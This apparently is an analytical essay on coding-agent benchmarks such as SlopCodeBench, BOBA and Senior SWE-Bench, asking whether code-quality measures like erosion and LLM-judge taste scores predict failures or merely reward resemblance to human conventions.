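Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and a CC of 21, and five functions with 25 lines and a CC of 4 each. The large function has a mass of 21 × 10 = 210. Each small function has a mass of 4 × 5 = 20, so the five total 100. The erosion is 210 / 310 ≈ 0.68, which is also the average for the agents' programs.

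Suppose a programmer cuts the large function into four functions with 25 lines and a CC of 6 each. No function exceeds the limit of 10, so erosion falls to zero, but the program still makes the same 20 decisions. If each new function handles one programming language, adding another language has probably become easier. If the programmer just cut the function every 25 lines, the code may be harder to follow than before, but erosion is still zero.

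Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' runs. Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 human-written Python projects, which had an average erosion of 0.34, and found that erosion increased over time in 53% of them. Part of the gap could be explained by differences in the work, since the humans were writing different programs and an agent's checkpoint often adds a major feature to a small new program.

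Erosion also varied little with a project's popularity. It averaged 0.33 in hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars and 0.37 in projects with at least 10,000. If erosion strongly predicted trouble, it might be lower in popular projects, since they have usually survived many changes, although they also tend to be larger and older.

### Whether erosion predicts failure

SlopCodeBench's main scores measure program behaviour. A strict solve must pass the tests for the current checkpoint and all earlier ones, while an isolated solve must pass only the new tests. The table gives some of the leading results from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard.

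| Model and effort setting | Strict solves | Isolated solves | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 15.3% | 25.5% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 |

The best strict score in the original paper was GPT-5.5's 14.8%, or 29 of the 196 checkpoints. GPT-6 Astra has since raised it to only 32 checkpoints. Erosion does not appear to be a strong predictor of later failure, because GPT-6 Sol at medium effort has the highest erosion of the 34 runs on the leaderboard and also the second-highest strict score. Models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't rule out a smaller effect.

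Changing the instructions provides better evidence because the model stays the same. Orlanski and colleagues gave three models an extra prompt listing kinds of wordy and over-engineered code to avoid.

| Model | Erosion, basic prompt | Erosion, extra prompt | Strict solves, basic prompt | Strict solves, extra prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
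| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

The prompt greatly reduced erosion, but no model solved more checkpoints. GPT-5.5 went from 29 strict solves to 18. The prompt may have had other effects that hid a benefit. For example, agents trying to write less code may have left out checks the program needed. Eight checkpoints may also be too few for the harm from poor structure to appear. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that lower erosion prevents failures over this number of changes.

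Many of the failures have a simpler cause, which is that the new features work but something from an earlier checkpoint doesn't. GPT-6 Astra failed this way at 30 checkpoints, since it solved 62 in isolation but only 32 strictly. An agent can leave an old mistake in place without making its code any harder to extend.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, reach a similar conclusion from a larger experiment. They tested ten agents on 280 chains of 20 requests from 140 open-source projects. On average, the agents completed 95% of the requests when given each one separately, but only 51% when each request built on their own earlier work. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the drop to mistakes the agents missed, not to worse code. Once somebody had checked the agents' code, it was nearly as good a base for later requests as human code.

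Occasional mistakes could account for most of the drop, even if the agent's code doesn't become harder to work with. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of making a mistake on each request, and that a mistake spoils that request and every later one. The chance of completing request number i is then 0.95ⁱ, which averages 61% over 20 requests. This model is crude, since some mistakes don't affect later requests.

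These results weaken the case for judging agents' code by how much it resembles human code, but they don't show that structure never matters. Twenty requests are few compared with the number a large program receives over its lifetime. Agents also did all the later work, and human maintainers might find the same code much harder to change.

### Scores that may reward resemblance

Some benchmarks now score the quality of code directly. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* gives agents short requests, like those engineers send each other, that don't name the functions to write. The median request for a new feature is 466 characters long, compared with about 3,000 in SWE-bench Pro. A second agent follows expert-written instructions to adapt the tests to each submitted solution, so that they aren't too strict.

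The benchmark reports two scores. The basic solve rate counts solutions that pass all the behavioural tests. The tasteful solve rate counts only those that also pass quality checks. Snorkel AI lists these checks as a rubric, a check for unnecessary code, adherence to the project's usual practices, and taste relative to an expert's reference solution.

*Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place in July 2026, each with a tasteful solve rate of 34.7% (33 of 95 tasks). Opus 5 had a basic solve rate of 62.1% (59 tasks), so on 26 of those 59 tasks, or 44%, its code passed the behavioural tests but failed at least one quality check. METR's maintainers rejected a similar share of the changes that passed SWE-bench's tests, but this doesn't confirm that either standard tracks a need, because both could reflect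 the same preferences.

Some checks depend more on custom than others. A check for unnecessary code targets something plausibly harmful. Comparing a solution with a reference is riskier, because the judge may count differences from the reference as faults. Snorkel AI describes a judge that scores a solution's size, approach, tidiness, fluency and craftsmanship relative to the existing code and an expert's reference solution. Such a judge could still rate an unfamiliar approach above the expert's.

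The judges are a panel of two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Ehrenberg reports that the panel agrees with expert human annotators about as well as the single judge it replaced, and gives more consistent scores when it grades the same solution twice. Agreement with experts is useful for predicting what experts will accept, but it can't show that their preferences lead to better software, because experts and judges may share a convention that makes no difference to the software's quality.

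A judge can also favour style over correctness. Avraham's *All that glitters* describes an experiment at AI21 Labs in which a language model judged solutions to SWE-bench tasks. The model was strongly biased towards short, clean solutions that resembled the reference, over less polished ones that worked. The researchers first suspected that it had memorised the reference solutions in training, but the bias persisted on tasks too new for that to be possible. More detailed instructions that put correctness and completeness ahead of brevity and style largely removed the problem.

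Faros AI's *The effort halo* describes a related bias. The company's judge gave extra credit to failed solutions that were structured like a careful engineer's work. Good solutions that failed for a trivial reason, such as a broken import, made up only about 1% of the high-scoring failures on SWE-bench Verified. Both accounts come from companies that build or sell tools for coding agents, and each describes the company's own judge.

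Human judges also disagree about whether fixes are valid. *Towards A Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation using an LLM-as-a-Judge*, from Google, reports agreement of only 0.307 among human assessors, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement improved significantly when the assessors shared a good rubric. However, a rubric written around one person's fix could produce the same agreement while leading assessors to reject other valid fixes, so its contents matter as much as its effect on consistency.

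*CodeTaste* compares agents' refactoring with that of human developers. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. Agents did well when the instructions described the reorganisation in detail, but they often failed to find the one that people had chosen when the instructions named only an area to improve. The comparison measures how well agents predict developers' choices, so a mismatch is evidence of poor design only if the agent's alternative was worse.

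### Needs and customs

A rule about the form of code serves a need if breaking it makes later failures or extra work more likely, and is a custom if it only describes what people usually do. To tell which, researchers could collect programs that pass the same tests, some that follow the rule and some that don't, and use them all for the same later work, such as adding a series of features or building a second application that uses the code. If the programs that break the rule fail more often or take longer to change, the rule belongs in the specification.

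By this standard, a reusable library is a need, because a second application that tried to use it would fail without it. Keeping a function name that existing code depends on is also a need. Low erosion is plausibly a need, but nobody has yet shown that it is, since the prompts that reduced erosion did not increase the number of strict solves. Cuadron and Gupta's comparison of agents' code with human code is close to the proposed experiment, and it found little difference once the mistakes were gone.

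Whether a rule is needed can depend on who works on the code later. METR raised the possibility that rules on documentation and formatting matter less for AI systems, which can write faster and remember more than people. It thought this somewhat unlikely, because good documentation and formatting generally help as projects grow. Researchers could test this by giving the later work to agents in one group and to people in another. If a rule turned out to help only human maintainers, a project that expects people to read its code would still have good reason to keep it.

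Once researchers know what a rule prevents, they can often test for that directly without prescribing how the code is written, as with the second application for the library. This is harder for readability, because poor readability makes work harder for people, and the only direct test is to time them as they make a change. Projects may also keep a custom because their maintainers like it. A benchmark that enforces such a custom should report the result separately from correctness, as Senior SWE-Bench does with its two solve rates, so that an unfamiliar program that works isn't mistaken for one that fails.
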